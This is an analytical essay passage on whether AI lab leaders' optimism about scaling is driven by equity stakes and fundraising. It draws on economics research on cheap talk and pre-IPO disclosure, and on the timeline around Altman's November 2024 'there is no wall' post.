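EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the final prospectus lists 1.77 billion staff options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. Exercising all the options would cost about $5.2 billion, at an average of $2.91 a share. The $232.5 billion pool averages about $43.9 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but the prospectus doesn't show how unevenly it is spread. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites outside estimates that nearly every employee became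 a millionaire on paper, and that about 600 early employees each hold more than $100 million.

The restricted stock accounts for about $85 billion of the total at the IPO price, and its holders hadn't yet worked long enough to receive it. That gives them a strong reason to stay, and to hope the price doesn't fall before they can sell.

Anthropic also depends on the reputation of its chief executive, Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts it among the five risks that stood out in the prospectus. If Amodei lost that reputation, recruits as well as investors would trust his next forecast less.

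### What the leaders own

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares before the IPO, or roughly 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the IPO price, Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion. On the second day of trading, the price fell from $97.17 to $88.30, which cut the value of his stake by about $2.1 billion.

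The founders sold very little of their stock in the IPO. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold 3.38 million shares for about $280 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), and the seven founders together received nearly $2 billion. Each of the Amodeis sold only about 1.4% of their shares. Founders who secretly expected progress to stall would have wanted to sell more, but buyers would have noticed a larger sale.

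The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. A founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion at the IPO price. The pledge weakens personal wealth as a motive, but a founder who cares about the causes that receive the money still benefits from a higher share price.

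The founders lose little control by giving away shares. Together they hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can give away up to 98% of their ordinary voting shares and still have a say in how those votes are cast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial interest in the company, can appoint a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This gives the founders another reason to keep the staff's confidence.

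Musk has far more money at stake than Amodei. Forbes estimated that Musk owned about 43% of SpaceX after its merger with xAI. The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. If investors had then valued xAI 10% higher, Musk would have gained almost $11 billion. Amodei would have gained about $2 billion from a 10% rise in Anthropic's IPO price. But most of SpaceX's value came from rockets and satellites, so AI makes up a smaller share of Musk's fortune than of Amodei's.

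Altman is the hardest case to explain by money alone, because he owns no shares in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) describes an October 2026 interview with Vanity Fair in which he was still explaining why he has none. Asked about a fall in the share price, he replied, "then it falls". He made the "there is no wall" post, and many stronger claims, without a direct stake in the price.

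Altman can still gain in other ways. If investors believe him, he gets to direct far more compute, and the leader of a successful lab has fame and influence over governments. He has also invested in the nuclear energy companies Oklo and Helion, which would benefit if AI needs much more electricity. OpenAI could also give him shares later. The press reported in 2024 that its board was discussing a 7% stake, though Altman denied that there was any plan to give him a giant one.

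Altman may also benefit from his employees owning shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. The dismissal had put in doubt a tender offer that would have let them sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Many employees were loyal to him or angry at the board, but they also stood to lose a lot of money if he didn't return.

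### Can staff keep a leader honest?

Employees who own shares have much the same bias as their leaders. A researcher who announces that progress has slowed may reduce the value of their own pay, so optimistic comments from staff aren't independent confirmation of what the chief executive says.

A leader's false claim that scaling continues might attract recruits but drive away the lab's best-informed researchers. These researchers see training results that outsiders don't, and those who first realized the claim was false could sell whatever shares they were allowed to and join a rival while their reputations were still high.

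Some prominent sceptics have left large labs. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued for years that bigger language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and he left in late 2025 to start a company with a different approach. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. But both may have had other reasons to leave. LeCun left after Meta had reorganised its AI work around other people, and Sutskever left OpenAI months after voting to dismiss Altman. Both also hold shares in companies they founded, which are worth more if new ideas matter more than compute alone.

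Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to give up a financial incentive without exchanging it for another. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the policy, OpenAI dropped it and promised not to take back shares that former staff had already earned, so he didn't lose the money.

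Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he expected very rapid progress and didn't trust the company to handle it responsibly. In 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people at almost everything, which was a bolder forecast than most lab leaders were making. His case is good evidence that an insider can sincerely believe in continued progress without being paid to say so, but it can't show whether Altman believed in it too.

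An employee named Coxon also resigned from Anthropic amid concern about risk, shortly before the company's prospectus appeared. The State of AI reports that Coxon had joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and told the Journal that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

People who leave because they fear rapid progress have a reason to warn the public. Someone who leaves because the latest training run was disappointing can take another job without saying why, and may still own shares in the old lab. So the shortage of public resignations by disappointed researchers is only weak evidence that few researchers are disappointed.

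## What do studies of other companies show about optimism before share sales?

Long before AI labs existed, company leaders had reasons to sound optimistic ahead of share sales. Economists have worked out how much of this talk a sensible listener should believe, and have compared what companies said and reported before selling shares with how the share price moved afterwards.

### How much can cheap talk convey?

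Cheap talk is a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener can't check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such a message can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different outcome.

Suppose a founder knows what a startup is worth, while an investor knows only that it's worth between zero and $100 million, with every value equally likely. The investor wants to pay exactly what it's worth. The founder wants the investor to pay $10 million more than that, but no more, because a much higher price would make the next round harder.

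If the investor believed any figure the founder gave, the founder of a $50 million company would say it was worth $60 million. The investor would learn to subtract $10 million, the founder would start adding $20 million, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the founder says only "low" or "high", and the investor takes "low" to mean a value below $30 million. The investor then pays the average of each range, which is $15 million for "low" and $65 million for "high". A founder whose company is worth exactly $30 million wants $40 million, which is equally far from both prices. Founders with less valuable companies do better by saying "low", and those with more valuable ones by saying "high", so no founder gains by lying. The investor's average error falls from $25 million with no message to $14.5 million with this one.

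Three different messages could be believable if the founder wanted only $5 million too much, but none would be if the excess were $25 million or more. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under fairly general assumptions, two sides can communicate more information as their interests get closer.

Investors should discount what founders say about their company's value, but usually shouldn't ignore it. If a founder wanted only the highest possible price, they would claim a high value whatever the company was worth, and investors could learn nothing from the claim. But most founders keep a large stake and have to run the company after the sale, so they share some of the investors' interest in a realistic plan.

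*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie freely, with the opposite extreme, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A fundraising pitch contains some of each, because an investor can check last quarter's revenue against the accounts but not a forecast of what a model will do in three years.

### What changes when the founder has to raise money again?

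Suppose a startup needs $10 million and an honest pitch would value it at $100 million after the round, so the existing shareholders would give up 10% of the company. By exaggerating, the founder could get a valuation of $125 million, and the shareholders would give up only 8%. But a founder who expects to raise more money later also has something to lose by exaggerating.

The startup will later need to raise another $100 million, at a valuation of $500 million. If investors have found out by then that the founder exaggerated, they will value it at only $400 million, and the holders will have to give up 25% of the company instead of 20%. After both rounds, the original holders would own 72% if the founder was honest, 73.6% if the founder exaggerated and investors didn't find out, and 69% if they did. Exaggerating gives the original holders a larger expected stake only if the chance of getting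 caught is below about 35%.

If the second round were only $50 million, exaggerating would be profitable unless the chance of getting caught were above 78%. So the prospect of a large future round is a good reason to be honest now. It matters much less to a founder who won't need investors again, or whose claim is too vague for anyone to disprove before the next round.

### Do companies talk more before they sell?

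Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, examined the disclosures of 41 small, listed industrial companies that were selling additional shares, and compared their share prices with those of similar companies that weren't selling. Six months before the sale, the sellers began publishing far more about themselves, especially in the categories where they had the most choice about what to say. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling too.

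Share prices rose before the offering both at companies that had suddenly begun to disclose more and at those that had kept disclosing as much as usual. But when the companies announced the share sale, prices fell much further at those that had increased disclosure, and these shares continued to do badly afterwards. Lang and Lundholm concluded that the extra disclosure may have been hype and may have let the companies raise money more cheaply.

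However, the companies didn't make more forward-looking statements than usual before a sale, when, as Lang and Lundholm noted, securities law expressly discouraged them. Claims that scaling will continue are forward-looking, so they most closely resemble the kind of statement that didn't increase in the study.

In 2005 the US securities regulator, the SEC, relaxed restrictions on what companies could say before selling shares. Shroff, Sun and colleagues (2013) found in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* that companies about to sell shares issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases than before the reform, and that the additional news was disproportionately good.

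Shroff and colleagues found no link between how much good news a company published before a sale and poor share performance afterwards. Such a link would be expected if the news had been hype. They also found signs that investors were better informed after the reform. The part of the gap between buying and selling prices that reflects traders' fear of dealing with someone who knows more fell by about 17%. Share prices typically fall by 2% to 3% when a company announces an offering, and this fall was about 0.7 percentage points smaller after the reform.

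Shroff and colleagues warn that their test for later price falls had little statistical power, so they may have missed some hype. They also cite related work that found hype before but not after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US company reporting. That could explain why Lang and Lundholm, whose data came from 1992, got a different result.

A burst of good news before a share sale is weak evidence of exaggeration by itself, because an honest company also has more to explain when it's asking for money. The share price afterwards and who sells are more revealing. Swedroe's *Equity Offerings & Tail Risk* summarises a study in which 27% of companies suffered a price crash in the financial year after an offering that included existing holders' shares, compared with 22.3% when only the company sold shares. The difference is fairly small, and it could mean that the sellers had talked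 the price up or that they had seen trouble coming and kept quiet.

### Do companies flatter their accounts before an IPO?

Much of the research on optimism before IPOs concerns reported earnings, because accounts are easier to measure than speeches. The best-known study, *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998), covers 1,649 US companies that listed between 1980 and 1992.

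Teoh and colleagues measured accruals, the accounting adjustments that make reported earnings differ from cash flow. A company can legally raise its accruals by counting a sale before the customer has paid, or by assuming that few customers will fail to pay. Teoh and colleagues estimated each company's normal level from its sales growth and the accounts of others in its industry, and treated anything above that as the managers' choice. They then sorted the companies into four equal groups by this excess and followed their share prices for about three years.

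Shares in the group of companies with the highest unexplained accruals trailed the market by 38%, compared with 12% for the group with the lowest. Other ways of measuring returns put the gap between the two groups at roughly 15 to 30 percentage points. The companies with the most cautious accounts were also more likely to sell shares again later, at 41% against 37%. This small difference is what we would expect if a reputation for caution makes the next sale easier.

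A gap like this requires buyers who believe flattering accounts, because investors who saw through the accruals would have paid less at the start. The gap doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Teoh and colleagues list three possible causes of high accruals in a footnote: managers may be misrepresenting the company's prospects, they may sincerely be too optimistic, or they may have chosen to go public when accruals were already high.

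Later researchers have challenged the finding. Ball and Shivakumar (2008), in *Earnings quality at initial public offerings*, found that companies going public report more conservatively, and argued that the usual estimates of managers' discretion are too high around large transactions. For example, a company that has just raised money may buy inventory and offer customers more credit, which raises accruals even if managers aren't manipulating the accounts.

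Youngki Jang and Jung Eun Park examined 1,922 US IPOs from 2002 to 2023 and counted the companies that later corrected their pre-IPO accounts, as they explain in *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They found 156, or about 8%, and 115 of these corrections came only after the shares had begun trading. Even so, companies that had just listed were less likely to announce a correction than comparable companies that had been public for longer.

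Two other studies suggest that the pressure depends on when insiders need to sell. *Earnings management in Malaysian IPOs* found that companies with aggressive accounts did worse than cautious ones only if they had listed during the East Asian financial crisis, when owners may have needed cash. Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues found that companies managed their earnings before the end of the lockup rather than before the IPO. The lockup is the period after an IPO when insiders can't sell their shares.

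The evidence now leans against the idea that most companies inflate their accounts to go public. It is less useful for judging speeches and interviews, because auditors check accounts and companies have to correct serious mistakes in them, while optimistic public remarks are not normally audited or formally corrected.

### Do companies wait for investors to become optimistic?

Optimism and share sales can also coincide because companies sell when investors are already excited. Baker and Wurgler (2002), in *Market Timing and Capital Structure*, followed US companies that had gone public between 1968 and 1998. The sample shrank from 2,839 companies in the first year after listing to the 715 that still had data ten years later. Companies that had raised money when their valuations were high had less debt, and this effect took well over ten years to fade by half. Baker and Wurgler concluded that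 companies had sold shares when the price was high and never fully reversed the effect on their debt.

In a survey of chief financial officers, two-thirds said that how much the market over- or undervalued their shares was important when they decided whether to issue more.

Alti (2006), in *How Persistent Is the Impact of Market Timing on Capital Structure?*, found strong evidence of market timing but disagreed about how long its effect lasts. Companies that listed when many others were doing so raised an average of 76% of their previous assets, against 54% for those that listed in quiet periods. They mostly kept the extra money as cash, which suggests they had sold more shares than they immediately needed to. Within two years, they had borrowed enough to eliminate the difference in debt. *Testing Theories of Capital Structure and Estimating the Speed of Adjustment* (2009) also found support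 for market timing, and found that companies return to their preferred level of debt at a moderate speed.

Companies can time the market without misleading investors. Baker and Wurgler describe one version in which everyone is rational, and companies sell shares when investors have less reason to fear that insiders are hiding bad news. In the other version, managers sell because they believe investors are overpaying. In both versions, investors' excitement leads to the share sale. If a leader sounds confident shortly before a funding round, a good product launch may have caused both the confidence and the round.

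### What if the leader believes it?

Some leaders are sincerely too optimistic about their own companies. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) looked for such leaders at 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994 by examining what chief executives did with their own stock options.

A chief executive's job, reputation and savings all depend on the same company, so they should usually exercise their options once the share price is well above the exercise price, and put the money somewhere safer. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held options for too long or regularly bought more of the company's shares. On average, those who held their options earned no more than they would have by investing in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which counts against the idea that they had good inside information.

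The overconfident chief executives in Malmendier and Tate's study invested more when their companies had plenty of cash and cut back when they didn't. Malmendier and Tate argue that these executives thought the market undervalued their companies' shares, so they were reluctant to sell new ones even to pay for projects they believed in. By contrast, a leader who knows the company is overvalued sees a chance to sell shares for more than they are worth.

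Executives may hold options for reasons other than overconfidence, such as delaying tax or obeying a board rule. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared this measure of overconfidence with assessments based on four-hour interviews with 67 people who later ran public companies. The nine who had held their options too long scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, which fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people. But the group was very small, and the interviewers hadn't rated overconfidence directly.

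Malmendier and Tate mention that boards may choose chief executives partly for their overconfidence. Investors could do the same when choosing between founders. If ten founders sincerely disagree about how fast a technology will improve, and investors give most of the money to the two most optimistic, the leaders of the best-funded companies will be unusually optimistic even if nobody has lied. Fundraising can therefore give power to people who sincerely believe an optimistic claim, as well as tempt others to make the claim without believing it.

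### Promises about a distant future

A startup with no product has little to offer investors except a story about what it will become. In a 2014 paper on entrepreneurial storytelling, Raghu Garud, Henri Schildt and Theresa Lant argued that an ambitious story wins support but also sets the expectations by which backers later judge the company, which makes disappointment more likely. Founders then have to revise the story to keep their backers' confidence.

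Promises about a future too distant to check can postpone the disappointment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls this "deep hype". It involves promises to transform civilisation at an indefinite date, so it can attract money for much longer than ordinary hype, which usually surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and fades when that disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise. If so, investors aren't always the victims of exaggeration, since early investors also gain when later ones pay more.

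This theoretical paper draws on public statements and documents. It asserts, without testing this, that changes in the predicted arrival date of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) often reflect funding cycles. It is also hard to separate false promises from true ones using the concept, since a promise that nobody can verify today may still come true.

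People expected runaway technological progress before there was much money in predicting it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea back to the historian Henry Adams in the 1900s. It also describes how the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that a "singularity", a point beyond which machine intelligence would transform human life, was inevitable. A lab leader could easily have absorbed these ideas long before having shares to sell. But a long history doesn't make a belief accurate, and Fisher and Severini think those who call the transformation inevitable have a great deal to prove.

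### What each explanation predicts

A leader's optimism before a share sale could be strategic exaggeration, sincere overconfidence or accurate inside knowledge. A leader who exaggerates strategically knows the truth is less impressive and has most to gain from hiding it just before a sale. An overconfident leader has no reason to change the message after the sale and would say the same to colleagues in private. A leader with accurate inside knowledge should become more optimistic when good results arrive, whether or not the company needs money.

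| Evidence | Strategic exaggeration | Sincere overconfidence | Accurate inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of claims | Stronger before share sales, weaker afterwards | Much the same all year | Stronger after good internal results |
| What the leader says in private | More cautious than in public | As optimistic as in public | As optimistic, with data to support it |
| The leader's own shares | Sells when it won't attract notice | Holds too long, for no extra return | Holds, and earns more than the market |
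| View of the sale price | Generous | Too low | Too low until investors see the evidence |
| Later results | Usually fall short | Usually fall short | Match the claims on average |
| If false claims become more costly | Claims get weaker or vaguer | Little change | Little change, or more detail |

Disappointing results would be evidence that a leader's optimism wasn't based on inside knowledge, but they can't show whether the leader was lying or mistaken. Private messages from the time would be much better evidence of that. Good results are ambiguous too, because an overconfident leader can be lucky, and a dishonest leader's claims can come true through progress that nobody at the company expected.

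Accurate claims could also cluster before funding rounds, because a lab that gets an excellent result may announce it and then use it to raise money. A clearer sign of strategic exaggeration would be claims that weaken after the money arrives, even though the technical results haven't changed.

These explanations can also be true at the same time. A leader may sincerely believe that scaling will continue, have good data for the next year, and still describe the following five years more confidently in the week before a funding round.

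### Why AI labs are different

Most of these studies depend on a daily share price. A private lab's shares get a new price only in occasional funding rounds and staff share sales, so researchers can't see a daily price fall when investors notice they overpaid. If a lab raises money every few months, almost all its statements come shortly before one round and shortly after another.

Private investors are also harder to fool. The IPO buyers that Teoh and colleagues describe had seen almost no news about a company and had to rely on a prospectus with one to three years of accounts. A lab's large investors can ask to see results from unreleased models, so a leader would gain less from public exaggeration than the studies of listed companies suggest. But some of these investors, including early shareholders and suppliers, may not mind if the price is too high.

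The basic model of cheap talk has only one listener, but lab leaders speak to investors, recruits, customers and governments. A claim that doesn't persuade a well-informed fund may still persuade a young researcher to join. Leaders might therefore make the same claim all year, for reasons that have little to do with the next funding round.

The measure of overconfidence also works poorly for AI lab leaders. Anthropic's founders kept nearly all their shares in its IPO, which resembles the behaviour of Malmendier and Tate's overconfident chief executives, but founders who correctly judged from inside knowledge that the company had good prospects would have kept theirs too. Altman has no OpenAI shares to hold or sell. A lab that can't fund its training from profits has to sell shares even if its leader thinks the price is far too low, so frequent fundraising isn't a sign that the leader privately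 expects scaling to stall.

There are also only a handful of frontier labs. Teoh and colleagues needed more than a thousand companies to find their average difference, and many companies with aggressive accounts must still have done well. Even if exaggeration before share sales were common, that would be weak evidence about any particular leader. The comparison has been closest for SpaceX and Anthropic since they listed in 2026, because their shares now have a daily price and thousands of owners who have never seen an unreleased model.

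## What happened around the "there is no wall" post of November 2024?

Altman's post followed several press reports that new models were improving less than hoped. The order of the reports, the leaders' replies and the funding deals rules out some explanations of the post.

### The reports about Orion

The Information first reported that large language models seemed to be improving more slowly, in a story about Orion, OpenAI's internal name for its next big model. According to TechCrunch's 9 November summary, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the gain was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion might not be reliably better at coding. OpenAI had set up a "foundations team" to find ways to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

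Reuters extended the story to other labs on 11 November. Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, cited three unnamed people who knew of delays and disappointing results at major labs trying to beat GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, who had championed scaling at OpenAI before leaving to found the rival lab Safe Superintelligence, told them that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

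Bloomberg published the most detailed account on 13 November, and NDTV carried it in full. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training its Orion model in September, and that the model had missed the performance the company wanted. Orion did poorly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. The next version of Google's Gemini was also falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as its size and cost warranted.

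Most of the sources were anonymous, but three newsrooms heard much the same thing about three labs, and Sutskever said part of it on the record. The insiders described results that fell short of their own hopes, and none of the reports gave figures for prediction error. The reports are therefore better evidence about whether more compute was producing abilities that users notice, which is reading (b), than about whether pretraining error still followed the fitted law, which is reading (a).

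### What the leaders said

OpenAI declined to comment to both Reuters and Bloomberg, so Altman's post on 14 November was the closest thing to an official answer. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) presented it as an apparent response to The Information's story. It also cited a post from that February in which Altman joked that the scaling laws were "decided by god". Anyone who remembered the joke could easily have thought he was now defending those laws. But shortly before the reports appeared, he had also written on Reddit that GPT-5 would not be out that year and that agents would be the next thing to feel like a giant breakthrough. Those comments fit reading (c), in which progress continues from all sources combined.

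Amodei gave his view in a five-hour podcast episode that came out on the same day as the Reuters story, so he must have recorded it earlier. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic about Claude 3.5 Opus, the company pointed to this interview. In it, Amodei said of the scaling laws that he would "bet in favour of them continuing, but I'm not certain of that". This supports reading (a), though he presented his view as a bet.

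In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei compares scaling to a chemical reaction that stops if any ingredient (model size, training time or data) runs out. He thought the labs might run out of data, but synthetic data or reasoning models would probably get around the problem. By then he had moved to reading (c), because a trend that needs reasoning models to continue is no longer the pretraining trend.

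Amodei also made a claim of type (d), a named ability by a named date, and few other claims from those weeks were as easy to check. Anthropic's newest model solved about 50% of SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, up from 3% or 4% for the best model at the start of the year. He guessed that the figure would reach 90% in another year.

Asked what might cause a slowdown, Amodei said that the field might need a new technique to unblock progress, but that he had seen no evidence of this so far. If Bloomberg's sources were right about Claude 3.5 Opus, this made Anthropic's position sound better than it was. His statement could still have been true, since a model can follow the fitted scaling law exactly and still be poor value for money.

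Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated reading (a) most plainly. When an analyst asked on Nvidia's earnings call of 20 November whether scaling had stalled, Huang replied that pretraining scaling "is intact and it's continuing", as Computer Weekly reported. He added that this was an empirical law, not a physical one, and that pretraining alone was no longer enough. Huang doesn't run a frontier lab, but he sells to nearly all of them, and Keegan pointed out that a plateau would be very bad news for a company that Wall Street expected to grow extremely fast. Huang had already made a second argument in October, when he told a conference in India that the industry had found another scaling law, for computing power used while a model answers, which would also create demand for chips.

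Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, was less upbeat. "The low-hanging fruit is gone. The hill is steeper," he told the New York Times' DealBook Summit in early December, according to Landymore's *Google CEO Says Easy AI Gains Are Over*. Pichai didn't "fully subscribe to the wall notion" and saw no reason to stop adding compute, but he thought the next stage would need deeper breakthroughs. His view is reading (c), with a warning that compute alone won't achieve reading (b).

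According to the conference's own summary, Pichai said that AI development was slowing down. A week later he told Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO talks about the future of AI, Waymo and quantum computing*, that he was excited about the progress ahead, and that harder problems would "distinguish the really elite teams". Google had no funding round to protect, which may have made it easier for Pichai to admit that progress was getting harder, but he also used the admission to promote Google's researchers.

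Sutskever went further on 13 December, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet" to supply data. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected agents and synthetic data to come next. So he accepted reading (c) and thought that labs would soon be unable to benefit from (a). This was consistent with the formula, because Kaplan and colleagues had found a smooth curve only where data was not the bottleneck. Sutskever was saying that data had become the bottleneck, a view that also suited his new company.

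The five disagreed about pretraining, but none said that AI progress as a whole had stopped. Most favoured the answer on pretraining that suited what they were selling. Amodei fits this pattern less clearly, because he was raising money at the time and still said he wasn't certain.

### The money on either side of the post

| Date | Deal or announcement | Days from Altman's post |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | OpenAI closes its $6.6 billion round | 43 before |
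| 22 November | Amazon announces another $4 billion for Anthropic | 8 after |
| 27 November | CNBC reports SoftBank's offer for OpenAI staff shares | 13 after |
| 23 December | xAI announces that it has closed a $6 billion round | 39 after |
| 27 December | OpenAI says it needs to raise more | 43 after |
| 7 January 2025 | Reuters reports that Anthropic is close to raising $2 billion | 54 after |

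Altman can't have written the post to close the October round, which had already closed. OpenAI wasn't about to run out of cash either. It had more than $10 billion in cash and available credit and was expected to lose about $5 billion that year, according to a copy of CNBC's report on Newsio (2024). At that rate, the money would have lasted about two years.

But OpenAI still needed its investors. The October money depended on the company changing its corporate structure and removing a cap on investors' profits within two years, according to The News. In the December post that set out the new structure, OpenAI wrote that it would "once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined". The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of January that OpenAI was discussing a round of up to $40 billion.

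OpenAI's October valuation was also high enough to fall a long way. Fortune (2024) calculated that investors had paid about 13 times OpenAI's projected 2025 revenue, while Alphabet, Google's parent, traded at 5.3 times. In the worked example earlier, a ten-point drop in confidence in scaling cut OpenAI's valuation by $28 billion. So Altman had a good financial reason to answer the reports about Orion, even with no funding round open.

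The staff share sale gave Altman less reason to write the post. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that SoftBank was offering $210 a share, the October price. About 400 current and former employees had until 24 December to decide whether to sell, and each could sell up to $10 million. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had been pressing OpenAI for a larger stake, according to NBC10 Boston, so the buyer needed little persuading. If the post made staff more optimistic, it gave them a reason to keep their shares.

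Anthropic was much closer to a deal. *Amazon ploughs another $4 billion into Anthropic* (Wood, 2024) cites a report that Anthropic had been in talks since September at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. *AI startup Anthropic to raise $2 billion at $60 billion valuation* (Tong, Hu and Sriram, 2025) put the figure at $60 billion by 7 January, more than three times the valuation of about $18 billion in its previous round. The November reports of diminishing returns evidently hadn't deterred these investors.

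Amazon's $4 billion came as convertible notes, a loan that would turn into shares in the new round. If the notes converted at that round's price, Amazon would get about 6.7% of Anthropic at a valuation of $60 billion, but 11.4% at $35 billion. Anthropic therefore still stood to gain from investors' confidence after it had Amazon's money.

So Amodei had a more immediate financial reason than Altman to sound certain, yet he sounded less certain. Two days before the Amazon announcement, he told a conference that current models "are not smart enough" or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*). This counts against the simple theory that lab leaders exaggerate whenever it helps them financially, but less against the theory that they exaggerate subtly enough to protect a reputation for candour.

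xAI made the most direct link between progress and funding. Its announcement, xAI (2024), opened with the claim that "xAI's progress is accelerating rapidly" and went on to name the investors. Musk had promised that summer that Grok 3, its next model, would be the most powerful AI in the world by every metric by December. The Decoder noticed that the funding announcement didn't mention this deadline. It said only that Grok 3 was in training. Investors put in $6 billion anyway, so a missed date does not seem to have cost xAI much.

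The timing of the post is weak evidence about motive, because there were so many deals. Every day between 2 October and 7 January was within 25 days of at least one of the six events in the table, so a post on any of those days would have looked close to a share sale. Altman posted during the longest gap between events. The press reports match the date far better, since Bloomberg's had appeared the day before. He was very probably replying to bad publicity, which a leader would have wanted to do whether he was sincere or cynical. He may also have been thinking about the next funding round, but the dates can't show that.

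### What OpenAI knew about reasoning models

OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September. The company's charts showed o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had seen a similar effect in his earlier research on poker. He told a conference in October that letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Poker is a special case, but the result shows why OpenAI's researchers thought they had a way round the limits of pretraining.

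Outsiders could therefore know in November that a second kind of scaling existed. They couldn't know how well the next model was doing. OpenAI announced that model, o3, on 20 December, 36 days after Altman's post, with these scores:

| Test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 48.9% | 71.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.0% | 87.7% |
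| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,891 | 2,727 |

o3's scores were very large gains for three months, though newer models have long since passed them. It scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and no earlier model had reached 2%. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle test designed so that memorised knowledge is of little use, it scored 75.7%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. o3 reached 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, but those last 12 points were very expensive, so the new kind of scaling had steeply rising costs too.

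The public couldn't use o3 until April 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, then found that the released version scored about 10%, which was still at least five times the previous best. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute, or a different set of the problems, to get its higher figure.

OpenAI didn't say when it first saw good results from o3. But training and testing such a model takes a while, so Altman had probably seen encouraging results by mid-November. In that case, his optimism was based at least partly on accurate inside knowledge.

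### GPT-4.5 and the case against pure scaling

Orion was still unreleased when OpenAI announced o3, and that day the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was behind schedule and extremely expensive. On 12 February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without built-in reasoning. *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot* (Nusca, 2025) reports that two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5.

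In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, published the same day, Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had every reason to release a GPT-5, with billions of dollars to spend and rivals close behind. If it was releasing Orion under a lesser name, he reasoned, it must have failed to improve the model enough to call it GPT-5. He concluded that Altman had been "bluffing" and that Orion had fallen short of what the scaling laws implied. He said OpenAI would now have to combine many methods, including longer thinking time and probably synthetic data.

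GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it wouldn't break benchmark records. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

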